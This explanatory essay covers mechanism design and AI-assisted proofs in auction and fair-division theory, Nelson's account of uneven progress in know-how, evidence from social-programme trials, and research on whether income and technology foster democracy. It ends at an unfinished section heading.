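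In the standard example, the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, in hundreds of dollars. The value exceeds the cost half the time, by 1/3 on average when it does, so full efficiency would yield an average gain of 1/6. A mediator could achieve this by charging the buyer the seller's stated cost and paying the seller the buyer's stated value. Both would then do best by being honest, because each person's statement affects whether the sale happens but not the price that person faces. But the mediator would lose the whole gain on every sale, which averages 1/6 over all cases, including those with no sale. According to the theorem, no other scheme can do the same with a smaller subsidy.

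The best procedure that needs no outside subsidy completes a sale only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. A simple game can achieve this if the buyer and seller each write down a price and trade at the midpoint when the buyer's is higher. The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium of this game, in which neither side gains by changing strategy alone. The seller asks for two-thirds of the cost plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two-thirds of the value plus 1/12. If 1 stands for $100, a seller with a cost of $40 asks for about $52. A buyer who would pay up to $60 offers about $48, so they don't trade and miss a gain of $20.

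Let *d* be the difference between value and cost. Its probability density is 1 − *d* for positive differences, so the average gain is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, or about 84 per cent of 1/6. The procedure loses 44 per cent of worthwhile sales but only 16 per cent of the gains, because the sales it loses are those with the smallest gains. A cruder rule, in which a coin toss decides who makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, does somewhat worse.

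| Procedure | When a sale happens | Average gain | Share of full gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full efficiency, with a subsidy of 1/6** | Value exceeds cost | 1/6 | 100% |
| **Best procedure without a subsidy** | Value exceeds cost by at least 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| **Coin toss for who makes the offer** | The other side accepts | 1/8 | 75% |

### Getting round a theorem

No mediator or pair of negotiators, however skilled, could beat 9/64 in this example. The reason is an argument called the revelation principle. Any bargaining procedure, including one that nobody has invented yet, can be replaced by a referee who asks each side privately for its true amount and then makes the moves that side would have made if it played as well as it could. The result is the same, and neither side has any reason to lie, since that would only make the referee play badly on its behalf. Any limit on procedures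 in which people report honestly therefore applies to all procedures.

Intelligence is useful for deciding which condition to give up. A government might pay the subsidy. A market might bring together many buyers and sellers, since the losses shrink as each trader's influence on the price falls. Lecture notes from Ohio State University describe a change in ownership that also works. Suppose that, in the same example, two people each own half of the object. Both state what the whole object is worth to them, and whoever states the higher value takes it and pays the other a third of that value. Each person then does best by being honest if the other is honest, and the object always goes to the person who values it more. This works because neither person knows whether they will buy or sell, so a seller's incentive to exaggerate the value and a buyer's incentive to understate it cancel out.

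The assumption that buyers' valuations are private could also fail if a machine could accurately infer them from past purchases. That would remove the obstacle, though buyers would have good reason to object.

Designers can also accept some loss, which mathematics can bound. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best procedure without a subsidy always secures at least half of the full gains from trade, however the buyer's value and the seller's cost are distributed, as long as the two are independent. No higher guarantee is possible. Earlier work had placed the best possible guarantee between 0.317 and 0.736 of the full gains.

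### Auctions, schools and kidneys

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth $500 to a bidder. If the best rival bid is $450, the bidder wins and pays $450 whether they bid $500 or $600. If the best rival bid is $550, bidding $600 means paying $50 more than the painting is worth to them. Bidding less than $500 gains nothing and can lose them a worthwhile purchase, so it is best to bid honestly whatever the others do. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply here because bidders can pay and care only about their own purchases, and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply if the seller has no secret cost. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) notes that the wider Vickrey–Clarke–Groves family of rules extends the guarantee of honesty and efficiency to many auctions and public-goods problems.

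The guarantee doesn't cover revenue. New Zealand used second-price auctions for radio spectrum in 1990, and in one of them a firm that bid NZ$100,000 paid the second-highest bid, NZ$6. The rule had worked as the theory predicted, but the government looked foolish. American economists later designed spectrum auctions in which prices rise over many rounds and bidders can see what others are offering. In 2016 and 2017 the United States used a two-sided design to buy frequencies back from television stations for about $10 billion and sell them to mobile companies for nearly $20 billion.

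School places raise a different problem, because the designer can't use prices. New York City used to let its roughly 90,000 high school applicants list up to five programmes. Some applicants received several offers and many received none, while some schools hid places to fill them privately. In 2003 the city adopted a method based on work by the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley. A computer sends each student's application to their first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants who rank highest by its own criteria, up to its capacity, and turns away the rest. Rejected students go to their next choice, where they may displace somebody, and the process repeats until nobody moves. Students who can list as many schools as they like never gain by misreporting their preferences.

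Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Parag Pathak and Alvin Roth, who helped design the system, reported in *The New York City High School Match* (2005) that about 3,000 students did not get a school they had chosen, down from 30,000 the year before. Some of that drop must come from letting families list more programmes, now up to twelve, and the new method did not create any good schools. However, it was easy to adopt. City officials had sought help themselves, knowing that a similar method assigned American doctors to hospitals. One authority controlled admissions and could change the rule without building anything, and families still filled in a ranked list.

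Kidney exchange has to work without payment, because nearly every country bans the sale of organs. A patient whose willing donor is incompatible can swap donors with another such pair, or join a ring of three pairs. Finding the largest set of swaps when rings can't exceed three pairs is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and real pools of patients are usually easier to solve. In 2007, David Abraham, Avrim Blum and Tuomas Sandholm wrote a program that solved realistic simulated cases with 10,000 pairs.

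### What AI has added

Economists designed most of these rules by hand. In 2002 Vincent Conitzer and Sandholm proposed having a computer design them, an approach they called automated mechanism design. The program treats who gets what and who pays how much, for every combination of reports, as unknowns. It then searches for the rule that raises the most revenue, for example, while ensuring that nobody gains by lying or loses by taking part. This calculation is routine for a small auction. But with ten buyers and ten items, if each buyer has two possible values for each item, there are 2 to the power of 100 combinations, more than any computer can list.

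In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2019), Paul Dütting and colleagues trained a neural network to turn bids into allocations and payments, rewarding it for revenue and penalising it whenever a bidder could have gained by lying about how much they valued the items. Its designs came close to the best known auctions in cases that economists had solved, and it also produced designs for cases that they hadn't. But bidders usually still had a small incentive to lie, so the method gave a good approximation without the guarantee that a theorem would provide.

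Sometimes a formula can replace the whole search. In *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values*, Liu, Liu and Wang (2026) found an explicit best auction for any number of buyers and items when each item has the same two possible values, drawn independently for every buyer. They also proved that once the number of possible values can grow, finding the best auction is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of counting problems, even with a single buyer. Some other hardness results lost their support in October 2026, when OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which they rested. That hypothesis is a stronger assumption than the belief that NP-hard problems have no fast general method. NP-hardness and #P-hardness results don't depend on it and still stand.

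Language models now help with the mathematics itself. Economists thought the coin-toss rule for bargaining always secured at least half of the full gains, until researchers found cases in 2021 where it secured about 49.5 per cent. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A New Lower Bound for the Random Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, looked for worse cases with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score well. They fixed the probabilities for the buyer's value and had the system write code that set the probabilities for the seller's cost. It found a wavy distribution under which the rule secures only 48.2 per cent, and the researchers checked this figure with exact arithmetic. For *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026), OpenAI's Codex searched numerically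 for bad cases and inferred formulas from them. The researchers spotted a recurring pattern in the formulas, and GPT helped them prove the resulting bound.

When people divide indivisible goods, such as heirs sharing furniture or a couple splitting its belongings, every possible division may leave somebody envious. Quanta Magazine's *With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It’s an Unfair World* (2026) describes a standard that researchers proposed in 2016 as the most promising for such cases. Under this standard, called envy-freeness up to any item (EFX), one person may envy another's share, but the envy must disappear if any single item is removed from that share, even the least valuable one. For years nobody knew whether such a division always existed.

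Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026), in *EFX Need Not Exist*, proved that an EFX division does not always exist. Their counterexample has three people and eight items, and the items can overlap in what they offer, as two coats do. The researchers translated the question into a long logical formula and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a formula; they did not need a language model. The solver proved that an EFX division always exists for three people and seven items. By working through the cases in that proof, the researchers found a counterexample with eight items, which they then simplified until a person could check it by hand. As with trade, designers can avoid the problem by relaxing a condition, since three people can always reach an EFX division if they may leave one item out. The question remains open for four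 or more people when the value of a share is the sum of the values of its items.

*EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General Valuation* (Alkassar, Ashuri and colleagues, 2026) shows that three people can always divide items fairly if two of them have compatible tastes. Two people's tastes are incompatible if there are two ways of splitting some items into two piles, and one person prefers both piles of one split while the other prefers both piles of the other. The researchers found their first proof with an AI's help and later developed a second by extending an older human argument.

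The help from language models is uneven. Researchers working on *Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Thiele Voting Rules with Voter Interval Preferences* (2026), which concerns electing committees, asked a model for an algorithm and got a wrong one. When they pointed out the error, it suggested the approach they eventually used, but repeatedly failed to prove it worked. It then proved a key step at the first attempt. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), Song Zuo and David Woodruff describe how Google's model, after several rounds of correction, extended an auction theorem from bids that are fractions to bids that can be any positive number. One proof in *Fractional Pareto-Optimality in Multiwinner Voting* (2026) needed a result in geometry, which the researchers found by searching the literature with language models.

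These results suggest that AI speeds up the theory of institutions for the same reason it speeds up the rest of mathematics, which is that a proof can be checked without waiting for a policy to take effect. The checking is also becoming automatic. In the Applied Modeling Lib project, which covers markets and social choice, language models have translated 38 research papers into Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can verify. But most of the new results are a long way from any institution in use. For example, no market will change its rules because a worst case moved from 49.5 to 48.2 per cent. *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions* (2026) leaves out slightly better bounds that AI had suggested, on the grounds that the arguments were obscure and gave no new insight.

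### Who chooses the conditions?

Arrow called his conditions "value judgments", and mathematics can't determine which of them a society should give up. Boston faced a choice of this kind when it replaced its school admissions system in 2005. Suppose Ana has a place at North School but prefers South, and Ben has a place at South but prefers North. Cara also wants North, and the city's rules give her priority there over Ben. If Ana and Ben swap, both are happier, but Cara has a fair complaint. Economists had proved that no method can always respect such priorities and also always make every exchange that helps some students without making others worse off.

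A task force at first recommended a method that allows swaps. School officials preferred the one that respects priorities, partly because they thought trading priorities would undermine the reasons for granting them, and the city adopted it. Neither side had made a mathematical error. The theorem meant that they had to choose between the two methods, but how much weight to give each consideration was a value judgement on which people could reasonably differ.

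The theorems also assume that people recognise their own best strategy, but often they don't. In laboratory second-price auctions, many people bid more than the object is worth to them. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer studied applicants to Israeli graduate programmes in psychology, who were matched by a method under which ranking programmes honestly was the best strategy. Applicants could list some programmes twice, once with a scholarship and once without. About a fifth of those who ranked such a programme put the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out.

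Designers can respond by choosing rules that are easier to understand. In an auction where the price rises step by step, a bidder only has to decide whether to stay in at the current price. In theory this gives the same result as a second-price auction with sealed bids, but in experiments published in 2017 the economist Shengwu Li found that people made far fewer mistakes in the rising-price auction. He also described part of the difference mathematically by defining an "obviously" best strategy, one that a person can recognise without working through every possible case. Designers can now require their rules to provide such a strategy, though it took experiments to show that real bidders needed it.

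## Why has know-how grown faster in medicine and computing than in schooling and crime policy?

In *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* (Nelson, 2002), the economist Richard Nelson contrasts advances against disease with the lack of progress in schooling. He thinks differences in how easily people can test a practice explain much of that contrast, though he calls his argument a very preliminary exploration. Nobody can test a way of teaching children to read as quickly as Shengwu Li could study bidding in a laboratory, where he could count people's mistakes the same day.

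### Physical and social technologies

Nelson's main example of know-how is a heart operation. The surgeon and the anaesthetist learned their skills partly from textbooks and partly by watching and imitating others, and they can't put everything they know into words. Their equipment also embodies much know-how, since an anaesthetist can use a machine without knowing how to build it. The team also has to divide up the work and coordinate it.

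Nelson calls this last kind of know-how *social technology*, meaning ways of dividing, coordinating and managing work. *Physical technology* is what engineers usually mean by "technology", a recipe or blueprint for what to do with which materials. Most complicated activities need both, but in different proportions. Heart surgery relies on drugs, instruments and monitors, whereas teaching relies mostly on how a teacher and a class interact.

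### Why some practices are easier to improve

Nelson argues that technique and understanding evolve together. A new technique raises puzzles, researchers work on them, and their answers suggest the next technique. The transistor, for instance, gave scientists a reason to study materials more closely and a way to get funding for it. The fields where technology has advanced fastest all seem to have a strong applied science or engineering discipline behind them.

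Nelson thinks an applied science grows strong when people can experiment on the practice itself and get clear results. In his view, attributing schooling's slow progress to a weak science of education leaves open why some sciences are weak.

Aircraft design shows what this requires. An engineer can test a model of a wing by itself in a wind tunnel, change its shape while keeping everything else the same, and measure the lift that day. A full-sized wing of the same shape will behave in much the same way, so other engineers can copy the design and improve on it. Nelson calls this work "off-line", meaning away from where people use the technology. It never replaces trials in actual use, but it eliminates many bad ideas cheaply. Software is an even better case, because a programmer can run thousands of tests in a few minutes and every copy of a program is identical to the original.

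Progress can begin without any theory. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tried six remedies on twelve sailors with scurvy, and the two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. Nobody knew about vitamins, but Nelson points out that a cure like this can spread anyway, because citrus juice is a definite substance and almost anyone can follow an instruction to swallow it. But in the 1860s the Royal Navy switched from lemons to West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C, and scurvy broke out on its Arctic expedition of 1875. To copy a practice reliably, people need to know which of its features matter, and in this case they didn't know until the discovery of vitamins.

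Suppose a teacher gets excellent results with a new way of teaching fractions. Another school can copy her worksheets, but not her knack for noticing which child is lost or the mood of her class, and nobody knows how much those contributed to her results. Nelson reports that methods which worked in experimental schools have consistently been hard to reproduce elsewhere. It may also take years to find out what the children have retained.

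Research on learning tends to be either relevant to classrooms or precise. Nelson quotes a 1999 report by the US National Research Council, which found that pupils arrive with preconceptions about how the world works and may go back to them outside class if the teacher never engages with them. Teachers can use this finding, but it is much less specific than the finding that citrus fruit prevents scurvy. Brain scientists get more precise results, but only by controlling conditions so tightly that their experiments no longer resemble a classroom.

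### Corn, polio and company management

In *Physical and Social Technologies, and Their Evolution*, Nelson compares two physical inventions with two social ones.

| Invention | What people copy | How they judge it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hybrid corn** | A seed and a routine for growing it | Profit, visible on test plots and neighbours' farms | First sold in the 1920s; nearly all American corn growers used it by the 1950s |
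| **Polio vaccine** | A specified substance | Fewer cases and no serious side effects | A large blinded trial showed that Salk's vaccine worked; Sabin's oral vaccine then replaced it in most countries |
| **Quality circles** | Meetings where workers discuss how to improve products, run differently in each firm | No agreed measure | Fashionable in the early 1980s; most statistical studies found no clear effect, and interest faded |
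| **Multidivisional company** | Separate divisions, each responsible for a few products or markets | Profit, which many other things also affect | Became the standard form for large, diversified firms |

The multidivisional company suggests that social inventions can succeed. It spread widely, although nobody could run a controlled test of it. Nelson says firms adopted it largely on faith and abstract arguments. He also knew of no serious research showing that the version in use when he wrote was much more efficient than the one from fifty years earlier. If he is right, an institution can spread without a good test but is hard to improve without one. However, Nelson chose the four examples himself, so they can illustrate his theory but not confirm it.

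In this theory, know-how grows faster where it is easier to test, so some physical technologies should advance slowly too. Nelson gives breast and prostate cancer as examples, because doctors must wait years to learn whether a new treatment saves lives. However, the American death rate from breast cancer has fallen by about 40 per cent since the late 1980s. Treatment improved despite the slow feedback, perhaps because everyone agreed on what to measure.

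### Three rules for a technological fix

Weinberg recommended technological fixes for social problems but gave no clear way to tell which problems they could solve. Daniel Sarewitz and Nelson proposed three rules for doing so in *Nature* in 2008, using vaccination and the teaching of reading to explain them.

Hill's *Three rules for technological fixes* quotes the first rule, that the technology "must largely embody the cause–effect relationship connecting problem to solution". A vaccine does this because nearly everything that matters happens inside the body after the injection. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* reports that Sarewitz and Nelson noted vaccination succeeds in the United States despite "a notoriously dysfunctional health care system". A reading method, by contrast, depends on how each teacher uses it.

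The second rule is that people must be able to assess the effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria. Vaccines have always had opponents, but it is hard to dispute that a disease has stopped appearing, and this helps doctors, parents, insurers and manufacturers work towards the same end. The third rule is that research helps most when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists. Vaccination had such a core two centuries ago, developed through folk wisdom and trial and error rather than basic research.

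In 2000 the US National Reading Panel reviewed controlled studies and concluded that children learn to read better when teachers systematically explain how letters correspond to sounds (phonics). Sarewitz and Nelson were too gloomy when they later said that no method of teaching reading had achieved lasting dominance, and that there was no compelling evidence of better results even over a century. But many schools went on teaching in other ways for years after the panel's report, and phonics cannot make up for a teacher's lack of training.

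The rules were also a poor guide to which technologies would succeed. Hill reports that Sarewitz and Nelson applied them to climate change and favoured research on capturing carbon dioxide from the air over research on low-carbon energy. Since then the price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 90 per cent, while air capture still removes only a tiny amount of carbon dioxide. Solar panels arguably already met the rules, since they have a standard core and an obvious measure of progress in the price per watt. The rules seem more useful for spotting unpromising fixes than for choosing among promising ones.

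### Rossi's iron law

If Nelson is right, rigorous tests of social programmes should often give unclear results, and successful programmes should be hard to copy. The best evidence comes from randomised trials, in which researchers assign people by lottery to a programme or a comparison group. With enough people, the two groups start alike on average, so the programme probably caused any large difference that appears later.

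The sociologist Peter Rossi spent decades reading evaluations of American social programmes. In *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules* (Rossi, 1987), he proposed, half in jest, an "iron law" that the best guess about any large, untested social programme is that it has no effect. His "stainless steel law" added that better evaluations are more likely to show no effect. Weak studies often credit a programme with improvements that its participants would have made anyway, and random assignment removes that mistake.

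One of Rossi's cases shows how a programme can change when others copy it. In a Baltimore trial, researchers gave released prisoners small payments for three months, and re-arrests fell by 8 per cent. Texas and Georgia then ran nominally the same programme through their state employment agencies, which paid people only while they were out of work, as with ordinary unemployment benefit. This discouraged the former prisoners from taking jobs, and the reduction in re-arrests disappeared.

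Rossi later found the law embarrassing. In *The "Iron Law of Evaluation" Reconsidered* (Rossi, 2003), he admitted it rested on his impressions rather than a systematic count. By then he thought quite a large number of good evaluations had found worthwhile effects, though perhaps the majority still found little or nothing. He also thought most evaluations were too poor to show anything either way.

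### Fifty years of crime trials

The criminologists David Farrington and Brandon Welsh collected every English-language randomised trial from the previous half-century that measured offending and had at least 100 participants. In *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World* (Stevenson, 2023), the economist and law professor Megan Stevenson uses their survey to argue that most criminal justice reforms have little lasting effect. Only 29 of the 122 trials (24 per cent) found a statistically significant improvement. In 77 (63 per cent), the result favoured the intervention, whether or not the difference was statistically significant.

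Although these figures are bleak, some of the programmes probably worked. If none had any effect, chance alone would produce a significant improvement in about 2.5 per cent of trials, or three out of 122, rather than 29. Unpublished failures and selective analysis must account for some of the difference, but unpublished failures could explain all of it only if more than a thousand trials had been run.

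The successes were hard to repeat elsewhere, however. In a Minneapolis trial, police arrested some people accused of domestic violence and gave others advice or told them to leave for a while. Arrest led to substantially fewer repeat incidents over the next six months, and Rossi listed the result among his exceptions to the iron law. The government then paid for six more trials in other places, and only one found a significant benefit from arrest.

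Project HOPE in Hawaii jailed people on probation immediately and briefly each time they failed a drug test. The first trial showed large falls in drug use and time behind bars. At least 160 places adopted the model before trials at five new sites found no detectable improvement over ordinary probation. In a later trial in Hawaii with the original judge, participants failed fewer drug tests but spent as many days in jail as the comparison group.

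A Chicago programme that taught teenagers to stop and think before reacting cut arrests for violent crime by 45 to 50 per cent, but its effect on later groups was close to zero. The researchers suspected that the programme had expanded faster than it could recruit good counsellors. That would fit Nelson's theory closely, since a counsellor's skill is hard to write down.

Stevenson instead thinks trials have shown that small interventions seldom change much. She compares people's lives to an orange in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom when somebody stops pushing it. Someone who leaves a job-training course, for example, still faces whatever made work hard to find before. She also thinks that what she calls the "engineer's view" of society, in which researchers find the right lever and pull it, is mostly a myth. If she is right, cheaper trials would mainly produce more disappointing results,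 whereas on Nelson's account they would help people find and improve the programmes that work.

### What 141 school trials could detect

Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019), in *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative*, provide evidence for both explanations. They reviewed 141 large trials, involving 1,222,024 pupils, that two funders in Britain and the United States had commissioned to test ways of raising achievement. The average improvement was 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary). According to Loughborough University's *Uninformative trials and their causes*, this means that a random pupil from the programme group would outscore a random pupil from the comparison group 51.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the programmes had no effect.

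That supports Stevenson, because the average effect is small and, over so many trials, fairly precise. But the individual trials were very imprecise. The range of plausible effects in each was on average 0.30 standard deviations wide, so a typical trial that measured the average effect of 0.06 was consistent with anything from a loss of 0.09 to a gain of 0.21. A head teacher reading the results could not tell whether the scheme did harm or produced a gain well worth having. The University of York (2019) notes that such trials often cost more than £500,000 each.

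The average effect of school programmes matters less than it seems to, because schools don't have to adopt the average programme. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, and many more fail earlier in cell or animal tests. Vital City's *Is Transformational Change the Only Thing That Matters?*, a reply to Stevenson, similarly argues that most attempts fail in other fields too. Medicine still advances because doctors can identify the drug that works and give every later patient the same molecule. School trials are worse at identifying what works, and a successful programme is harder to reproduce exactly in other schools.

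### Programmes that worked

Trials also give a biased picture of social policy, because nobody runs one to test what seems obvious. Rossi's "zinc law" is that only programmes likely to fail get evaluated. He considered old-age pensions America's most successful social programme, yet nobody had rigorously tested whether sending retired people money raised their incomes. Together with Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for the elderly, pensions had dramatically improved the lives of older Americans. Stevenson likewise excludes direct effects from her claim, since food fills hungry people whether or not it changes the course of their lives.

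But the longer-term record is poor even for established programmes. Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that reviews trials, counted 13 large randomised trials that the American government had commissioned to test programmes Congress had already authorised. Eleven found either no significant benefit on the main outcomes or small gains that faded soon after people left. Of the other two, one found sizable effects and the other found modest ones.

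Some successes have survived repeated tests. In several cities, giving teenagers summer jobs reduced their involvement with the criminal justice system, though it did not raise their later earnings or improve their schooling. Extra police patrols in high-crime areas reduce crime there slightly. Stevenson also mentions trials in which better street lighting in New York and the restoration of derelict land reduced crime, although nobody had yet repeated them.

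Many of the measures that worked are easy to specify. Rossi was confident that government agencies could calculate and deliver cheques precisely, but he doubted that they could tailor services to each client on a large scale. A street lamp works equally well whoever installs it. One exception is Project QUEST, which helps low-income workers in San Antonio train for better jobs. Straight Talk on Evidence reports that it produced sizable earnings gains that were still present nine years later.

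Repeated testing can build up a stock of usable programmes in social policy too. *The Evidence Effect*, by J-PAL, a research network that runs trials on poverty, highlights more than 30 programmes that the network thinks deserve wider use, drawn from over 1,200 completed trials. These figures don't give a success rate, because many trials test variations on one idea or aim to answer a scientific question.

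### Money and effort

Nelson acknowledged a simpler reason for uneven progress: some fields received more money. Drug companies neglected certain tropical diseases that were not necessarily harder to cure, because patients in poor countries couldn't pay. Research on teaching could also have lagged for lack of money. In 2023 the US government gave the National Institutes of Health about $47 billion and the Institute of Education Sciences about $0.8 billion.

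Researchers have also done little testing of crime policy. Mazerolle and colleagues (2023) found only 431 randomised trials in a worldwide database of 3,487 high-quality evaluations of policing, while medical researchers publish tens of thousands of trials a year.

Nelson doubted that funding was the main reason for the uneven progress, because many wants remain unmet even where meeting them would make someone a fortune. Parents, for example, would pay a great deal for a method that reliably taught every child mathematics. He also thought that spending heavily to improve a poorly understood practice was unlikely to work. Funders who share his view will spend more in fields where testing is already easy, so low spending may be partly a result of slow progress as well as a cause. We can't separate these two effects using the history of funding alone.

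### Making social programmes easier to test

If Nelson is broadly right, the gap between medicine and schooling depends on how cheaply and clearly people can test a practice, and they can sometimes change that. In schooling, detecting even a small improvement can take a very large trial. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement of 0.06 standard deviations, a trial that assigns pupils individually needs about 8,700 pupils. But most teaching methods apply to a whole class or school, so researchers usually have to assign whole schools, and pupils in the same school tend to have similar scores. If each school has 60 pupils in the trial, and 15 per cent of the variation in scores is between schools, the trial needs almost ten times as many pupils, or about 86,000 in 1,400 schools. Using the pupils' earlier test scores would reduce that number, but the trial would still be very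 large.

Tutoring software avoids much of this cost, because two pupils at neighbouring desks can use different versions and every school can run an identical copy. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (2025) pools experiments from American schools and reports an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations in studies published in journals. That is about three times the average in the large school trials, but smaller studies tend to report bigger effects, so the comparison probably overstates the software's advantage. Tutoring software is also an example of what Nelson calls substituting physical for social technology. Factories did the same when they replaced the coordination of workers with machinery that engineers could experiment on.

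Officials would need more than cheaper trials to decide which social programmes to adopt. The People Lab's *What makes research adoptable at scale?* (2026) reviewed 14 organisations that rate social programmes by the evidence for them, and found 22 different criteria among them. Most organisations considered how well a study was designed, but they typically ignored costs and political circumstances, which can determine whether an official adopts a programme.

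Some effects also appear only when everyone changes at once. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) argues that trials on individuals can miss them. A teenager who gives up social media while her friends keep using it may be left out, so her experience is weak evidence about a school where nobody uses it. Researchers can assign whole schools or towns instead, but that again leaves them with few cases to compare, and a country has only one constitution to experiment on. Rittel and Webber's point about one-shot trials holds best in such cases, unless simulations of people become accurate enough to experiment on instead.

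Nelson thought progress was also limited by what people are willing to do to get clearer results. Schools could make lessons easier to study by holding every teacher to a script, drugging disruptive children and jailing the parents of truants. Experiments would then have fewer uncontrolled variables, and researchers might well learn faster. He expected that most people would not want to go very far with such measures.

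## Did earlier advances in technology make government better?

Countries have lived through several large changes in technology, some earlier than others, and their history is the nearest thing to an experiment on whether technical progress improves government. It is not a very good experiment, because technologies such as printing presses and phone masts weren't distributed at random, and the places that got them first differed in many other ways. In a few cases, though, researchers have found an accident of geography that works almost as well as random assignment.

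Technology might improve government in two ways. It makes people richer, and richer people may demand better government and be more able to get it. It also changes how people communicate and monitor one another, which can make it easier to organise a protest, expose a bribe or check that a rival is keeping to a treaty.

### What counts as better government?

Technical progress is often easy to measure. An engineer can look up the price of a transistor in 1975 and today. Governance has no comparable measure, so researchers comparing many countries over a long period usually measure democracy instead. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, draws on ratings by more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. Its liberal democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and covers free elections, civil liberties, and courts and legislatures that can restrain the government.

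*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025 and only 18 that were becoming more so. Twenty years earlier, the figures were 12 and 27. About 74 per cent of the world's people now live in autocracies, up from 50 per cent in 2005.

How far democracy has fallen back depends on how one averages the countries.

| How countries count | Peak of the world average | Fall since the peak | When the average was last this low |
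|---|---|---|---|
| **Equally** | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | 1995 |
| **By population** | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | 1978 |
| **By size of economy** | 0.60 in 2000 | Over 36% | Not in the past 50 years |

All three rows use the same scores. In the first row, Timor-Leste counts as much as India, while in the second, India's decline pulls down the world average. Neither method is wrong, but a headline citing 1978 gives a rather different impression from one citing 1995.

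The scores also depend on experts' judgement. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at more objective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. They suggested that the experts might have become more pessimistic. Democracy is only one part of good government. Singapore has never done well on democracy indices, but few people would call it badly run.

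Government has almost certainly improved since 1800, when no country let all its adult citizens vote and slavery was legal in much of the world. But technology advanced during both the long rise of democracy and its recent decline, so technical progress doesn't always come with better government.

### Does getting richer make a country democratic?

In 1959 the political sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset argued that industry, cities, wealth and education develop together and lead to democracy. Social scientists call this modernisation theory. Rich countries are much more likely than poor ones to be democracies, but something in a country's past, such as the way Europeans colonised it, might have made it both rich and democratic without either causing the other.

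Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Income and Democracy*, tried to rule this out by comparing each country with itself at other times, a method known as country fixed effects. For example, they asked whether Colombia became more democratic, relative to the world trend, as it became richer, instead of comparing it with the United States, which is richer and more democratic. They used data on 150 countries from 1960 to 2000 and an index of political rights that also runs from 0 to 1.

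The usual comparison across countries implied that doubling a country's income would raise its score by about 0.05 after five years and by about 0.17 in the long run, a third of the gap between the United States and Colombia. Comparing each country only with itself reduced the estimated long-run gain to about 0.01, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The five-year gain also shrank to less than 0.01, but its margin of error still just included the original 0.05. The result was firmer when Acemoglu and colleagues left out the control for how democratic a country had been five years earlier. Comparing each country with itself over time then cut the measured effect of income by about three-quarters, and the margin of error no longer included the effect found across countries. They also used past savings rates and growth in a country's trading partners to look for changes in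 income that were unlikely to have political causes. They found no sign that income promotes democracy in either test, or in a comparison of 37 countries between 1900 and 2000.

Over 500 years, the link between growth and democracy reappears, with the fastest-growing societies also becoming democratic. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that countries took different paths at a few critical moments, above all colonisation, and that some paths led to both prosperity and democracy. In former colonies, the link disappears once they account for population density in 1500, the date of independence, and early limits on rulers.

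The method removes any change that happened in all countries at once. If radio and cheap travel spread democratic ideas worldwide in the same decades, the calculation would count the result as part of a general trend, not as an effect of technology. The finding is therefore evidence against the claim that a country becomes more democratic by growing faster than others, but it can't settle whether modern technology as a whole has favoured democracy.

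Other economists soon objected. *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)*, a working paper from Kiel, argues that the method was bound to find no significant effect, and that a small change to the method reveals a strong effect. In *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures*, Cervellati, Jung and colleagues (2012) found that the effect of income was real but differed between former colonies and other countries, which an average over both groups can hide.

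Debowicz, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Income and the (Eventual) Rise of Democracy*, propose that rising income at first harms democracy and later helps it. In a poor country, higher wages mean that people give up more pay for each hour they protest, and they badly need that money. In a rich country, another hour's pay matters less and people care more about their rights. The relationship would then be U-shaped, and a straight line fitted to a U can easily have a slope of zero. They found this pattern in data from 1960 to 2010 and in data going back to 1800, even when comparing each country with itself over time.

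If they are right, the richest democracies should be the most secure. But V-Dem reports that the United States' score fell by 24 per cent in a single year, moving it from 20th to 51st place. One country can't refute a statistical pattern, and Nord and colleagues found that American elections had so far changed little. Still, wealth evidently does not guarantee that a country will keep the checks on its leaders.

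Part of the link between prosperity and democracy may come from governance helping the economy. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Acemoglu and other colleagues estimated that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per head by about 20 per cent over 25 years.

### Printing and the wars of religion

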